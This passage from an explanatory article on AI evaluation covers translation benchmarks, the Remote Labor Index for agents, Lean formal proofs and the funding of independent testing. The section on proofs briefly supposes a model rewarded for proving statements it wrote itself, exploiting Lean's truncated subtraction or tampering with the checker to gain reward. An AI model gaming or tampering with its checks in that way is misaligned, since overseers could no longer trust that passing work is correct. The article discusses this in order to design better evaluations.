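| NLLB | 90.03 | 0.06 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.57 | 0.14 |

Most of the translations helped Aya Expanse 8B. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that it copes better with odd wording because it saw more translated text in training. Poor translation can't be the whole explanation, since NLLB's translations scored lowest but changed the gap between the models less than half as much as Aya's. The largest change came from a translator in the same family as one of the models being compared. This is only one case, but it suggests that benchmark developers should avoid translating prompts with a model related to one they plan to test.

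Most of these recommendations take little effort to follow, but the decline of significance testing in translation papers showed that this isn't enough to make people follow them. SacreBLEU spread because it saved researchers work, and evaluation software could do the same by recording prompts and calculating uncertainty automatically.

Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that not everything will transfer. A translation can be compared with its source text, while an open-ended request may have many good answers with little in common. They expect this difference to shrink as language-model tests move toward tasks with more tightly defined answers, such as programming and mathematics.

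### Measuring finished work

Those tasks are often harder for people to check than translations. A translation rater needs a minute to judge about a hundred words. Someone reviewing a large change to a program may have to read thousands of lines, run the software and look for faults that appear only in unusual conditions. If the minute-long ratings in the WMT example were hour-long code reviews, they would take 138,000 hours, and the reviewers would need to be programmers.

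Error marking is harder to apply to an agent's work than to a translation. A wrong step may not matter if the agent corrects it later, and a series of reasonable steps can still end in a useless result.

Saphra and colleagues recommend measuring what people can do with a system's output. In translation, researchers have counted how many edits a translator needs to make or tested whether readers can answer questions about the text. Such tests are still uncommon, but they don't require raters to judge quality in the abstract.

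The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It gives them real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

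A score of 41.3% is easier to interpret than a BLEU score, because it is the share of projects on which the agent's work could replace the professional's. The professional's version sets a standard of quality, and the agent doesn't have to imitate it. The score doesn't show how badly the agent did on the other projects, because it counts a design that needs ten minutes of corrections the same as a file that won't open.

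The method also relies on human judges, who may prefer an attractive result to a correct one when they decide whether the agent's work is good enough. Freelance projects also come with a clear brief and a finished product, which many jobs don't have. The index is therefore better evidence about the work it samples than about whether an agent could do someone's whole job.

### Proofs that a computer can check

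Mathematics offers a more reliable check. In a *formal proof*, every definition and step is written in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the statement is true as written, whether a person or a model found the proof and however persuasive it sounds.

Passing a proof checker is unusually close to the actual goal of producing a correct proof. A proof covers every case in the statement, whereas a test of a program tries only some of the possible inputs, so a model can pass the test with faulty code. Optimizing a model to pass the proof checker therefore produces correct proofs, as long as the checker is sound and the model can't tamper with it.

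The remaining weak point is the statement being proved. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so Lean will accept a proof that $n - (n+1) = 0$ for every natural number $n$, although most people would read that as a false claim about ordinary subtraction. A model rewarded for proving statements that it also wrote could exploit such differences. An expert has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, but this is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof.

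The checker also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting. Outside mathematics, the same method can prove that a program meets a written specification, which is valuable for software such as encryption. But nobody has a formal specification of a good translation or a harmless answer, so people still have to judge those.

### Who would pay for independent evaluation?

WMT depends on partners to fund its test sets and human ratings. Its 2026 partners include universities and language institutes, but also Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Cohere, which develop translation systems. The task's lead organizer works at Cohere and is the first author of the company's entry.

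These ties create a conflict of interest, though WMT has some protection against it. Many institutions run the competition together, and outsiders can recalculate the rankings from the published translations and ratings. Companies also benefit from the ratings they pay for, which they can use to improve their own systems and metrics.

Teams have a reason to enter WMT even if they expect to lose. Every team publishes a paper about its system, wherever it ranks, and the organizers explicitly invite interesting methods that aren't state of the art. But a company that comes tenth in an independent test of AI agents may lose customers, so it has good reason to publish its own tests instead.

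AI developers can afford independent evaluation and control access to their models. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for fees and access has a reason to avoid offending it. Customers would benefit from reliable results, but each would prefer someone else to pay, because a published ranking is available to everyone. Governments could fund the work, though they would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

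A regulator or a large group of customers could instead require all developers to pay into a common fund, with an outside body choosing the evaluators and tasks. No developer could then withdraw its money after a bad result. Developers would probably resist paying for tests that might embarrass them, and would have legitimate concerns about cost, delays and the security of unreleased models.
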